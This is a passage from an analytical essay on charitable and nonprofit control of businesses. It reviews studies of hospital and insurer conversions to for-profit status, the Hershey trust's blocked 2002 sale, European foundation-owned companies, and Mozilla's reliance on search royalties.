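The hospitals' accounts support the finding. Operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs, ended up 6 percentage points higher than they had been five or more years before conversion. Employment was lowest one to two years after conversion, when the death rate was highest. Total pay fell much faster than employment in the year of conversion, which suggests that the hospitals lost some of their most skilled staff. They later rehired some people, and the death rate came down. Picone and colleagues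 suspect that new managers cut too deeply and then reversed some of the cuts. The disruption of changing owners is a less likely cause, because deaths did not rise at hospitals that gave up for-profit status.

Sloan used discharge records from 1988 to 1996 to study elderly patients with five common diagnoses, and found that conversion had no effect on deaths in hospital. But among patients admitted for something other than pneumonia, the share who developed pneumonia as a complication rose from 3.8% to 5.0% after hospitals became for-profit. The share stayed at 4.2% at hospitals that did not convert. After Sloan adjusted for differences between patients, hospitals and areas, the increase was about half a percentage point and only weakly significant.

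Some of that increase may not be real, because it depends on which diagnoses a hospital chooses to record. Sloan describes a study by Silverman and Skinner of patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients that hospitals billed in the most expensive category rose by 37 percentage points at nonprofits that became for-profit and by 10 points at those that stayed nonprofit. Sloan looked for similar behavior in his own data and did not find it.

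Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) studied a later wave of conversions. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*), matching them by size, teaching status and region (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). They looked at the two years before and the two years after each conversion, leaving out the conversion year. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Conversion had no measurable effect on death rates, quality of treatment or the share of patients who were poor or from minorities. Jha concluded that focusing on whether a hospital is for-profit is "a distraction" from improving care (AJMC, *Financial, Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting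 to For-Profit Status*, 2014).

| | Picone and colleagues | Sloan | Joynt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that became for-profit | 133 | 49 | 237 |
| Period | 1984–1995 | 1988–1996 | 2003–2010 |
| Patients | Elderly, all diagnoses | Elderly, five diagnoses | Medicare patients |
| Effect on deaths | Higher within a year of admission, for two years | None in hospital | None |

The first two results are compatible. The average stay fell by 1.5 days at converted hospitals, compared with 1.1 days elsewhere, and converted hospitals transferred more patients to other hospitals. A patient who goes home early and dies a month later is counted as a death in Picone and colleagues' data but as a survivor in Sloan's. Even in Picone and colleagues' main analysis, the increase was statistically significant only for deaths within a year, not within 30 days or six months.

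Joynt and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the older one, because they examined the same two years after conversion in which Picone and colleagues found extra deaths. One likely reason for the difference is that by the late 2000s a government website, Hospital Compare, published quality figures for each hospital, so a new owner had more to lose by cutting staff too far. Standard quality measures also count deaths within 30 days of admission and could miss later ones. Chance may have played a part too, since an estimate based on 200 admissions can easily be too high. The older finding is still a warning about what can happen when a new owner cuts staff quickly and outsiders cannot see the effects.

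### Care for people who cannot pay

Studies of Medicare patients provide little evidence about charity care. Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, pays for its patients whoever owns the hospital, so a profit-seeking owner has little reason to turn them away. The Incidental Economist points out that Joynt and colleagues had no reliable measure of charity care and could not rule out a drop in it.

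Thorpe, Florence and Seiber (2000), the first national study of the question, tracked 431 conversions between 1991 and 1998 and found that hospitals provided less uncompensated care after becoming for-profit. At nonprofit hospitals that converted, it fell from 5.3% to 4.7% of spending, or by about $400,000 per hospital, according to California Healthline's *Uncompensated Care Linked to Hospital Profit Status Changes*. At public hospitals that converted, it fell by about half from 5.2%, or by about $800,000. Most of these public hospitals were small and rural, and their uninsured patients may have had nowhere else to go. Part of the fall could reflect stricter debt collection rather than less free treatment, but that would be little better for poor patients.

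*A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals* (Hadley, Gray and Collins, 2001) found almost no lasting effect. It compared 105 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1985 and 1994 with 278 that did not convert, but had seemed very likely to given their size, services and location. In the five years after conversion, the number of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, grew about 11 percentage points a year more slowly at the converted hospitals. But it had already been growing about 10 points more slowly in the three years before, so conversion is probably not the reason. Between 1993 and 1996, Medicaid admissions and emergency visits did not grow at significantly different rates in the two groups. The converted hospitals were somewhat more likely to close emergency rooms and addiction units, but these differences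 were not significant either.

That result is less reassuring than it looks. Almost 45% of the conversions happened in 1985 or 1986. If a hospital cut its services then and never restored them, a comparison of 1993 with 1996 would show no change. The control hospitals also differed in an important way, since only 32% had an emergency department at the start, compared with 72% of the hospitals that converted. Hadley and colleagues counted patients and services instead of spending on charity care, so their study does not directly contradict the national one.

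Buyers may also have chosen hospitals that were already providing little free care. Hadley and colleagues describe a study of 15 conversions in Florida, in which the converted hospitals provided less uncompensated care than other nonprofits both before and after the sale. Sloan found that for-profit companies tended to acquire hospitals with relatively few uninsured and Medicaid patients, and that the share of such patients then rose. But his records cover only inpatients, and hospitals provide much of their free care in emergency rooms and clinics. The national study comes closest to measuring what the hospitals spent on free care, and it suggests that converted nonprofits cut this spending modestly and converted public hospitals cut it severely.

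### A test based on state laws

Financial trouble usually precedes a conversion, which complicates all of these studies. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) therefore uses state laws as a cause of conversions that is unrelated to any particular hospital's condition. It covers 5,064 hospitals between 1991 and 2019, of which 509 became for-profit.

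About half the states have passed laws that regulate conversions. Herpfer and colleagues scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point for each of three requirements: approval by the attorney general, approval by another state agency, and a "certificate of need", a permit for major changes to health facilities. Scores changed 29 times during the period, and hospitals were less likely to become for-profit in states with higher scores. The researchers could therefore use the score as what economists call an instrumental variable, examining how hospitals' behavior varied with differences in the likelihood of conversion that came from the law, and ignoring differences that came from the hospitals' own troubles.

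The method depends on the laws affecting hospitals only through conversions, and some evidence supports this assumption. The laws had no measurable effect on hospital mergers in general or on conversions from for-profit to nonprofit. Leaving out states where companies had lobbied over the laws did not change the link between the laws and conversions.

Herpfer and colleagues found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and were less likely to employ social workers. The hospitals added intensive-care beds for surgery, which is profitable, and cut other intensive-care beds. In a separate comparison, emergency visits and costs rose at nonprofit hospitals near a converted one, so some patients seem to have gone elsewhere. Hadley and colleagues looked for such effects on neighbouring hospitals in the 1990s and found a significant increase only in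 births.

The estimated sizes of these effects are not credible, though their direction deserves more confidence. According to the study, an increase of one standard deviation in a hospital's likelihood of being for-profit reduced its emergency spending by $55,000 per bed. A full change from nonprofit to for-profit, which is at least two standard deviations, would therefore reduce spending by at least $110,000 per bed. But average emergency spending in the sample was only about $40,000 per bed. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the effect is large because it applies to hospitals in serious financial trouble, but even those hospitals cannot cut more than they spend.

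The converted hospitals cut spending on staff and buildings, but they also had to start paying taxes and received less in donations and grants. Their overall profits did not rise measurably. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Herpfer argues that the extra services nonprofit hospitals provide are worth about as much as their tax breaks and subsidies, so that "the whole thing looks like a wash". Even if that is true for the public budget, an uninsured patient who waits longer in a crowded emergency room is worse off.

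The study also suggests why nonprofit hospitals provide these services. To keep its tax exemption, a hospital has to meet conditions such as running an emergency room open to everyone and accepting patients on Medicaid. These services shrank once the conditions no longer applied. If Herpfer and colleagues are right, the threat of losing a valuable subsidy helped keep the hospitals to their mission. Their boards may have mattered too. In a smaller sample, conversion made a hospital 37.5 percentage points less likely to have a doctor on its board, and 26.8 points more likely to have someone with a business or law degree.

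### Private equity

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to resell them within a few years. They financed about a fifth of the conversions in Herpfer and colleagues' sample. *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, a study in the Journal of Financial Economics, found that hospitals bought by such firms were as likely to survive as others but cut jobs and pay. The number of doctors, nurses and other core medical workers fell at first and later recovered, much as staffing had at the hospitals Picone and colleagues studied. Cuts in administration lasted, especially at hospitals that had been nonprofit. Patients were less satisfied, but the study found no evidence that more of them died or were readmitted.

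*Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Song and colleagues, 2025) had more worrying findings. It compared Medicare patients at 49 hospitals that private equity firms had acquired with patients at 293 similar hospitals. After the acquisitions, salary spending fell by about 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, relative to the other hospitals. Deaths in emergency departments rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or about 13%. Both studies could be right, because an increase confined to the emergency department might not show up in figures for a whole hospital.

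Private equity firms buy both nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, so studies of their purchases measure the effects of converting a nonprofit and of an owner pursuing profit more aggressively.

Other recent studies compare hospitals by type of owner without following any change of ownership. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were slightly less likely to die during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%), but more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. This again suggests that studies should follow patients after they go home. But both results could be due to where for-profit companies choose to operate.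 Sloan cites research on elderly heart patients in which the difference in death rates between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals roughly halved when researchers compared hospitals in the same county.

### Insurers and their premiums

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, a network of regional companies, began as nonprofits, and several became for-profit from the 1990s onward. *Does It Matter If Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) studied conversions in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums after the conversion. Medicaid enrollment also rose in those markets, as one would expect if higher premiums had pushed some people out of private insurance.

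Dafny concludes that for-profit insurers are more likely to use market power when they have it. An insurer with a small market share cannot raise its prices much, whatever its legal form, because its customers would leave. An insurer that dominates its region can choose whether to charge more, and the nonprofits seem to have charged less than they could. This fits Sloan's evidence that for-profit rivals make nonprofit hospitals act more like for-profit ones. Better service seems unlikely to explain the higher premiums, because rivals that had not changed their form also raised theirs and had no obvious reason to improve their service at the same time.

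State officials sometimes protected a nonprofit's money but not its mission. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, its value, more than $3 billion, went to two new health foundations. The foundations could pay for clinics and research, but they had no control over the premiums the insurer charged. Officials could also refuse a conversion. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected a plan by CareFirst, the state's Blue Cross insurer, to become for-profit and sell itself to a larger company, and CareFirst is still a nonprofit.

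### Do the promises made at a sale hold?

When a nonprofit hospital is for sale, the state attorney general can often demand promises from the buyer, much as the attorneys general of Delaware and California later did with OpenAI. Sloan concluded that hospitals' missions generally survived conversion, largely because sale contracts protected them. His cases include two large teaching hospitals, in Wichita and Denver, that kept their missions and improved their finances under the company now called HCA. But none of the statistical studies compares hospitals sold with promises to hospitals sold without them, so the evidence that these promises work consists of individual cases.

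The promises also lower the sale price, because a buyer who must keep an unprofitable ward open will offer less. If the buyer then breaks its promises, the community has accepted a lower price for nothing. Sloan reports that companies that bought hospitals and converted them to for-profit earned returns well above their cost of capital, so some communities may have sold too cheaply.

**Mission Health.** The best-known dispute over such promises concerns Mission Health, a nonprofit group of six hospitals based in Asheville, in western North Carolina. HCA, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States, bought it in 2019 for about $1.5 billion, which went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust. Josh Stein, the state's attorney general, could challenge the sale, and he used that power to obtain stronger terms. HCA agreed to keep the hospitals open and maintain a list of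 services for ten years, twice as long as the original deal had required for some of them. It also agreed to build a psychiatric hospital and accept an independent monitor.

Doctors, nurses and patients soon complained of understaffing, long emergency room waits and the loss of cancer specialists. But the first monitor, a consulting firm called Gibbins Advisors, generally found that HCA was keeping its commitments. Gibbins was checking whether HCA followed the contract, which did not set a standard for the quality of care.

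Stein sued in December 2023. He argued that HCA had promised to keep providing emergency, trauma and cancer care at the level Mission had offered before the sale, and that a service can decline so far that the hospital no longer really provides it. HCA denied breaking the contract, saying it had promised only to keep the services open and had done so. Early in 2024 federal regulators found that conditions at the Asheville hospital put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and threatened to end its Medicare payments. HCA submitted a plan to correct the problems, and the regulators lifted the finding. Jeff Jackson succeeded Stein in January 2025 and took over the lawsuit, whose central question was still undecided.

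The federal threat produced a response within weeks, while the lawsuit had been running for more than a year when Jackson inherited it. A regulator that can stop a hospital's income has much more leverage than an attorney general who must persuade a court that a contract means more than it plainly states. But the federal rules are a minimum standard that protects patients at any hospital, whoever owns it, and they do not require HCA to provide everything Mission used to offer.

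The case shows that a monitor can find a buyer in compliance while the attorney general who negotiated the deal believes the buyer has broken it. It does not prove that HCA's ownership made care worse, because the covid pandemic began a year after the sale and hospitals everywhere lost nurses.

**Detroit Medical Center.** The promises in Detroit were easier to check. The Detroit Medical Center was Michigan's largest provider of charity care when the for-profit company Vanguard bought it at the end of 2010. Vanguard promised to spend $850 million on buildings and equipment over five years, keep the hospitals open for ten, and maintain the charity care policy. A nonprofit successor to the old owner was responsible for checking that it did. Tenet, another for-profit company, took on the same obligations when it bought Vanguard in 2013. By contrast, Allbirds' public benefit duties did not pass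 to the buyer of its shoe business.

These promises covered things an auditor can check, such as spending and whether a hospital is open, but not the quality of care. In 2016 the Detroit News reported that surgeons had been complaining for 11 years about dirty and missing instruments. The complaints began before the sale, but the sale did not fix the problem, and none of the main promises required the new owners to fix it. The ten-year commitments expired around the end of 2020.

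## What has charitable control of Hershey and other companies protected?

Charitable control has kept Hershey, the American chocolate maker, independent for more than a century. It has done less for the poor children the controlling trust exists to serve, because the trust has accumulated far more money than it spends on them. Foundation-owned companies in Europe also tend to be long-lived and profitable. But the best-known ones belong to foundations that want income, so they are weak evidence that a charity can make a company behave well when doing so costs money.

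### A school that controls a chocolate company

Milton Hershey built his factory and the town of Hershey in rural Pennsylvania. He and his wife Catherine had no children, and in 1909 they created a trust to run a boarding school there for orphan boys. In 1918 he gave the trust almost everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. By 2002 the trust had 32% of the shares but 77% of the votes, because the company had a dual-class share structure. The trustees can therefore choose every director, and nobody can buy the company without their consent.

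Different people have wanted this arrangement to protect the education of poor children, the company's independence, or the town's factory jobs and headquarters. The trust deed protects only the children's education. As Klick and Sitkoff explain, it requires the school to be in Derry Township, which includes the town, and forbids the trustees to spend the money on anything but the school. But it gives them "full power and authority" over investments and does not require them to keep the company.

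According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, the Hersheys designed the deed to prevent later changes. The school at first admitted only white boys whose fathers had died, but later versions of the deed dropped the racial restriction in 1970 and the restriction to boys in 1976.

The school's dependence on dividends also affected the company. After the Second World War, Hershey's successor worried so much about swings in the price of cocoa beans that he rationed chocolate instead of building new factories, and put up silos to store a huge reserve of beans. Klick and Sitkoff think this is partly why Hershey never matched its rivals' sales abroad. A charity that needs a steady income can make a company too cautious, which hurts even a charity that only wants money.

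### The failed sale of 2002

By 2002 Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion, so trouble at the company could have damaged the school. In December 2001, just after the energy company Enron collapsed, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify their investments. The following spring they quietly decided to look for a buyer for Hershey.

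The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July. The company's chief executive told employees that he disagreed with the trustees, and residents held a rally to "Derail the Sale". Fisher was running for governor that year. He and his opponent both opposed the sale, and Fisher asked a court to stop it. A judge blocked it temporarily on 4 September. The trustees appealed, but two weeks later they gave up and turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

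| Date in 2002 | News | Hershey's closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | None yet | $62.50 |
| 25 July | The trustees' plan becomes public | $78.30 |
| 29 July | Newspapers speculate about buyers | $79.49 |
| 7 August | Both candidates for governor now oppose the sale | $71.89 |
| 4 September | The judge blocks the sale | $72.51 |
| 18 September | The trustees have abandoned the sale | $65.00 |

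After removing general market movements, Klick and Sitkoff estimate an abnormal return of 25.5% on the day of the announcement and almost −12% on the day after the trustees abandoned the sale. They conclude that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust itself.

Because they studied only one company, Klick and Sitkoff could have mistaken ordinary volatility for an effect of the news. To check, they calculated Hershey's abnormal returns on 600 random days in the years before and after these events. Movements as large as those on the two main dates were extremely rare. The fall on the day of the judge's order was less unusual and could have been chance. Shares in several other food companies also rose on 25 July, so something else may have lifted Hershey's shares that day, but adjusting for this only reduces the abnormal return to 22.6%.

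The dollar figures are too high, however. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% rise to the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, instead of its value before the jump, about $8.5 billion. The correct loss is about $2.2 billion, and the trust's share is about $700 million.

Even so, the trust may have given up more than that. On 25 July investors could not be sure that a sale would happen, so the share price probably stayed below what a buyer would eventually pay. Wrigley's offer was about $4 billion above Hershey's value before the news. The trust's share of that gain would have been about $1.3 billion, though Wrigley meant to pay partly in its own shares, which could have lost value.

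The study is less convincing when it treats the shareholders' loss as a loss to society. The judge expected a buyer to pay a high price and recover the money by cutting jobs and closing duplicate factories. In that case, part of the shareholders' gain would have come out of workers' wages. Klick and Sitkoff also accept that investors may have expected a buyer to overpay. The trust would have gained just as much from an overpriced offer, but at the expense of the buyer's shareholders.

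### Did the trust owe anything to the town?

In court, Fisher's office conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but saw no need for it to sell within weeks. The office argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity carries out its own purpose, and that this trust's purpose was the school.

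The trustees had the better legal argument. E. Daniel Larkin, a lawyer writing for Philanthropy Roundtable, points out that an attorney general may normally intervene only if trustees break the law or the terms of the trust, and that Fisher accused them of neither. Philanthropy Roundtable advises donors, who have reasons to want officials to leave charities alone. But many of the newspapers' legal experts also expected the trustees to win their appeal.

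Milton Hershey's wishes are harder to establish. He deliberately built the factory, the town and the school together, and gave orphans from the three nearest counties first claim on places at the school. This suggests he cared about the community as well as the children. But he considered selling the company more than once. He could also have used his detailed deed to ask the trustees to protect jobs or to give the town a claim on the trust's money, and he did neither.

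The town's protection was also expensive. Klick and Sitkoff put the trust's loss at about $67,000 for each resident of Hershey, or about $55,000 with the corrected figure. They do not estimate what the residents would have lost in a sale, so the town may have gained more than the trust gave up, but a charity for poor children bore the loss.

A stronger objection to their conclusion is that the children may have lost very little. The judge noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's expenses. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Another $700 million would not have helped any child if the trustees had left it unspent. But this objection justifies blocking the sale only if we assume that the trustees would keep failing to use the money.

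The children did have an interest in safer investments. The trustees' adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school. Hershey did not collapse, and the trust later became much richer, but that does not make the risk sensible.

Blocking the sale did not guarantee the town's jobs either. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, factory closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. The chief executive soon resigned, and the trust replaced several directors. An independent company also has to control its costs, although a buyer might have closed more factories sooner.

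The sale would not necessarily have meant abandoning the town. Wrigley had promised to maintain Hershey's commitment to it, and the trustees said they would sell only to a buyer who promised to keep the company there. Such promises can fail, as at Mission Health, but a promise to keep a factory open is at least easy to check. Pennsylvania chose a broader restriction. It passed a law, which Fisher's office had drafted during the dispute, requiring trustees to consider how their investment decisions would affect the community.

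### Later takeover bids and trustee scandals

Hershey has also stayed independent despite two offers from Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies and Cadbury chocolate. The company turned down $23 billion in 2016 (Yoshimori, 2022, *Looking a Gift Horse in the Mouth*), and the trust reportedly rejected a second offer in December 2024 as too low. These refusals do not prove that the trust wants Hershey to be independent forever, because an owner that refuses a bid over its price may still sell at a higher one.

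Nobody reliably protected the trust from its own trustees while they were keeping buyers away from the company. *Assessing the Perpetual Charitable Trust* (Pendergraft, 2021) describes a series of scandals. The trust spent millions of dollars on a golf course in which a board member had an interest. The attorney general's office investigated a property deal from 2010 to 2013. In 2015 board members spent millions more investigating one another for misconduct.

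In February 2016 the attorney general's office threatened to sue unless the board made changes by July. Shortly before the deadline, the two sides reached a settlement that included term limits for board members and caps on their basic pay. The attorney general's office, which had put the town's interests first in 2002, was also the only outsider with the power to discipline the trustees. Pupils and their families cannot vote them out, and the company's other shareholders have no say in choosing them.

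The timing of Mondelez's bid may also have mattered, because it came in the middle of this dispute, when trustees who hoped to settle with the state had little reason to provoke it by trying again to sell the company. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Hershey's independence is due to the trust's votes and how much to Pennsylvania's politicians.

### The money that has not reached children

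The trust's endowment grew from about $5.8 billion in 2002 to more than $17 billion in 2020, or more than $8 million for each of the school's about 2,000 pupils that year. Yoshimori estimates that the school spends about $139,000 a year per child, including college scholarships. This is generous, but it is less than 2% of the endowment.

American law requires most private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Klick and Sitkoff explain that the Hershey trust is exempt because tax law classes it as an organization that supports a school. Congress apparently created the exemption partly with Hershey in mind. Pendergraft presents a 5% payout as the kind of spending the law usually requires, and calculates that for a $12 billion endowment it would be $240,000 a year for each of 2,500 pupils.

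The trustees can reasonably say that a school meant to last forever should not spend everything it earns, and that twice the money would not make each child's education twice as good. But they could admit more children. The school grew from about 1,300 pupils in 2005 to 2,300 in 2014, so this criticism is fairer for the decades before 2005.

The deed makes it hard to use the money elsewhere. In 1999 the school's president asked a court for permission to give $25 million to an education think tank. The school had barely kept its accreditation at the time. The attorney general and former pupils objected, and the court refused because the plan went against the founders' intentions. In 2020 the same court approved a plan to spend $350 million on early education for disadvantaged children, which was much closer to the founders' purpose. This approval suggests that the deed is less of an obstacle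 to spending on poor children than the size of the endowment might imply.

This kind of hoarding is a form of mission drift, even though no investor caused it and the stated purpose never changed. A mission lock can stop trustees from spending money on other purposes without making them spend it on the stated one.

### How long foundation-owned companies last

Foundation-owned companies are much more common in northern Europe than in the United States, where tax law makes it hard for most private foundations to control a business. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) lists more than a dozen large European examples. In several of them, much as at Hershey, a charity holds most of the votes but outside investors own most of the shares.

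| Company | Charity's share of the votes | Charity's share of the profits | What the charity supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey (2005) | 79% | 31% | One school |
| Novo Nordisk, medicines | 77% | 28% | Medical research, humanitarian and social causes |
| Carlsberg, beer | 76% | 29% | Scientific research and education |
| Maersk, shipping | 51% | 41% | Culture, science, education and social causes |

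The German engineering company Bosch also belongs mainly to a charitable foundation, but has no outside investors of this kind.

The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have done much of the research on how such companies perform. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Studies have generally found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as investor-owned ones. This is surprising because nobody at a foundation gets rich if the company does well, so one might expect its managers to grow lazy.

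Low turnover among managers may mean that foundations give them time to carry out long projects, or that foundations are slow to dismiss bad managers. The companies' profits suggest that slow dismissal is not a severe problem on average. Foundation-owned companies can also dismiss their managers, as Novo Nordisk did with its chief executive in 2025.

A selection effect could explain part of the record. Eldar and Ørberg observe that the companies foundations own for income are nearly all stable businesses with famous brands or valuable patents. A founder is more likely to leave a foundation a thriving company than a struggling one. Such companies would probably have lasted longer than average under any owner.

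Survival rates also depend partly on how takeovers are counted. A company bought by a rival usually disappears from the statistics, even if its factories and products continue. A foundation with most of the votes can refuse every bid, so its company will survive longer by this measure whether or not it is better run.

### Two charities that made opposite choices

The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Britain's Wellcome Trust show that a company's survival may matter little to the charity that owns it. Both controlled drug companies and paid for medical research. In the 1990s and 2000s, when many drug companies were merging, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes treatment and considered several mergers. Its foundation refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave it much better off. The company instead kept working on a new class of diabetes drugs after several competitors had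 abandoned similar projects because of side effects. These drugs, which also treat obesity, made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest pharmaceutical company. In 2024 the foundation gave about $1.2 billion in grants.

The Wellcome Trust sold the drug company it controlled, as Hershey's trustees later tried to do with theirs. By the 1980s the trust was struggling to balance the company's need for money for research and foreign expansion against its own need for regular income for its charitable work. It sold its last shares to Glaxo, a rival drug maker, in 1995 and put the money into a wide range of investments. The Wellcome company lost its independence, but the trust is now one of the largest charities in Europe and still pays for medical research.

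Novo Nordisk is a good example of patience succeeding, but it is only one case, and the drugs could have failed. A foundation that had been just as patient and failed would be much less famous. The Wellcome case shows that a charity can keep its mission without keeping its company.

### Long life and fidelity to a mission

A company and its foundation can both last for generations while the intended beneficiaries receive almost nothing. Eldar and Ørberg cite a 1982 Danish government survey in which 64.4% of enterprise foundations, which control businesses, paid out nothing that year. The foundations put 78% of their income into their own reserves or businesses. Some saving is sensible, and one year's figures cannot show how many foundations never paid out. But the problem was serious enough that Denmark passed a law in 1984 requiring reasonable payments.

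The law gave officials a rule to enforce. In one case, a foundation owned all of a company's shares, but the company paid out only 6% of its surplus, and only half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation pointed to the company's investments and direct gifts, but the regulator rejected this defence and told the foundation to use its power as owner to obtain more money. Eldar and Ørberg think such rules have largely solved the problem in the main countries that allow foundation ownership. Hershey's trust, which is exempt from the American payout rule, is an obvious exception.

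There is less evidence on whether foundation-owned companies treat workers or the environment better than their rivals do. A 2025 study by Schröder and Thomsen found that these companies tend to score well on environmental, social and governance ratings. Eldar and Ørberg doubt that the ratings measure real social benefits, because rating agencies often disagree. They also note that Carlsberg's climate promises resemble those of its investor-owned rival Heineken, and that employees rate Carlsberg lower as a place to work (3.7 out of 5, against 4.3 for Heineken). A single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits their view that nobody should expect a brewery to behave differently just because its dividends fund science.

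### Companies held for income and companies held for their conduct

Eldar and Ørberg usefully separate charities that own a company for its income from those that own it to control how it behaves. Hershey, Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Bosch are owned for their income, which pays for the charities' work. Eldar and Ørberg's examples of companies owned for their conduct include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Greyston Bakery in New York, which hires people without interviews or background checks so that former prisoners and others employers usually reject can get work. Some companies are owned for both reasons. Patagonia's owners use its profits to protect the environment and also want it to make clothes in a less harmful way.

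A charity that wants income has little reason to quarrel with other shareholders. If Hershey earns another $100 million and pays it out, about a third goes to the trust and the rest to other investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that the law also aligns the aims of trustees and directors. The trustees must look after the trust's finances, and the directors must put shareholders first because Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation.

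The charity and other investors can still have smaller conflicts. The charity may want dividends now when investors would prefer growth, or, like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, it may be willing to wait longer than they are. It may also be too cautious, as Hershey's managers were after the war. The failed sale of 2002 showed that the disagreement can become expensive, but there the trustees who wanted to sell were on the investors' side, and the state stopped them.

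A charity that owns a company to influence how it behaves has a harder task, because it has to make the company give up profit. If Greyston had outside shareholders, they would earn more whenever it hired people who needed less training. The charity would have to refuse the shareholders repeatedly, which would be difficult if the bakery needed their money to survive. Eldar and Ørberg therefore worry less about a charity's influential donors than about investors in its company.

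Some conduct-based companies limit investors' power from the start. Better Society Capital, a British firm that finances charities and social enterprises, gives a nonprofit 80% of the votes and limits each commercial shareholder to 5%. It may pay shareholders no more than half of its accumulated profits. At Triodos, a Dutch bank that lends to environmental and social projects, investors buy certificates that give them a share of the profits while a foundation keeps the votes. These arrangements suit investors who accept the mission and do not expect the highest return. Neither company has had to raise as much money as a leading AI developer needs.

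It is unclear which group OpenAI now belongs to. Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations* summarizes an argument by Ørberg and Eldar that OpenAI's revised structure increasingly resembles a European enterprise foundation, which uses a company's profits to pay for charity. Fried and Reiter disagree, because OpenAI's foundation is still supposed to ensure that AI benefits humanity, even if that reduces profit. If the foundation starts to treat the company mainly as a source of money for grants, it will have fewer conflicts with investors, but also less reason to stop the company from doing something profitable and dangerous.

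## How has Mozilla's mission fared with one dominant customer?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has moved into advertising and dropped a promise about its users' data. Outside investors cannot be the cause, because a charity owns the whole company. The pressure comes mainly from dependence on Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and has supplied most of Mozilla's income for most of its history. But Mozilla's biggest problem is that it has lost most of its share of the browser market, mostly before it made the decisions that critics now call drift.

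### A company that belongs to a charity

The Mozilla Foundation began in 2003 as a California nonprofit that promotes choice and innovation on the internet. Its software is open source, so anyone may inspect, copy and change the code. In August 2005 the foundation set up the Mozilla Corporation, a wholly owned taxable company, to develop and distribute Firefox. It announced that the new company would pursue only revenue sources that suited users and the foundation's public purpose (Mozilla Foundation, 2005).

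The foundation oversaw the corporation but kept only three staff, while about 36 people worked for the corporation at the start, according to Kerrison (2005), in *Mozilla Foundation Forms Mozilla Corporation*. Two of the foundation's five directors, Mitchell Baker and Brendan Eich, were also the corporation's president and chief technical officer. The structure kept investors out, but it did little to separate the people running the business from those overseeing it.

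The 2005 announcement also described Mozilla's overriding goal as having a browser with enough market share to drive open standards. Open standards are shared technical rules that let any browser display any website, so no single company controls the web. Unlike Carlsberg's foundation, which needs only the brewery's profits, Mozilla needs users to pursue its mission, because website developers can ignore a browser that hardly anyone uses.

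### More money, fewer users

Baker (2007) explained that Firefox's users liked its built-in search box, and that payments from search companies spared Mozilla from constantly asking for donations. The payments soon became very large.

| Year | Total revenue | Royalties, mostly from search | Firefox's share of web traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $67 million | $62 million | 13% |
| 2010 | $123 million | $121 million | 34% |
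| 2014 | $331 million | $323 million | 15% |
| 2022 | $594 million | $510 million | 4% |

The Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2007) shows that a single search contract supplied about 85% of revenue in 2006. In 2014, when one search contract replaced another, the two together supplied about 90% of royalties. The traffic figures are for July of each year. The first comes from a different counter, so it is only roughly comparable to the others.

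Between 2010 and 2022, Mozilla's royalties quadrupled while Firefox's share of traffic fell by almost 90%. The number of users fell by less than that, because far more people were online by 2022. Searches also became more valuable to advertisers, and search companies competed for the default position. Royalties in the Mozilla Foundation's accounts rose from $162 million in 2011 to $306 million in 2013, after Microsoft reportedly bid against Google. For years, therefore, Mozilla's managers could not tell from its income that the mission was in trouble.

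Most of Mozilla's spending went on software, which accounted for $12 million of $20 million in 2006 and $213 million of $318 million in 2014. The accounts do not list advocacy separately. The nearest item, "program services", covers work such as education and fellowships, and made up about 3% of spending in 2006 ($0.5 million) and 4% in 2014 ($13 million).

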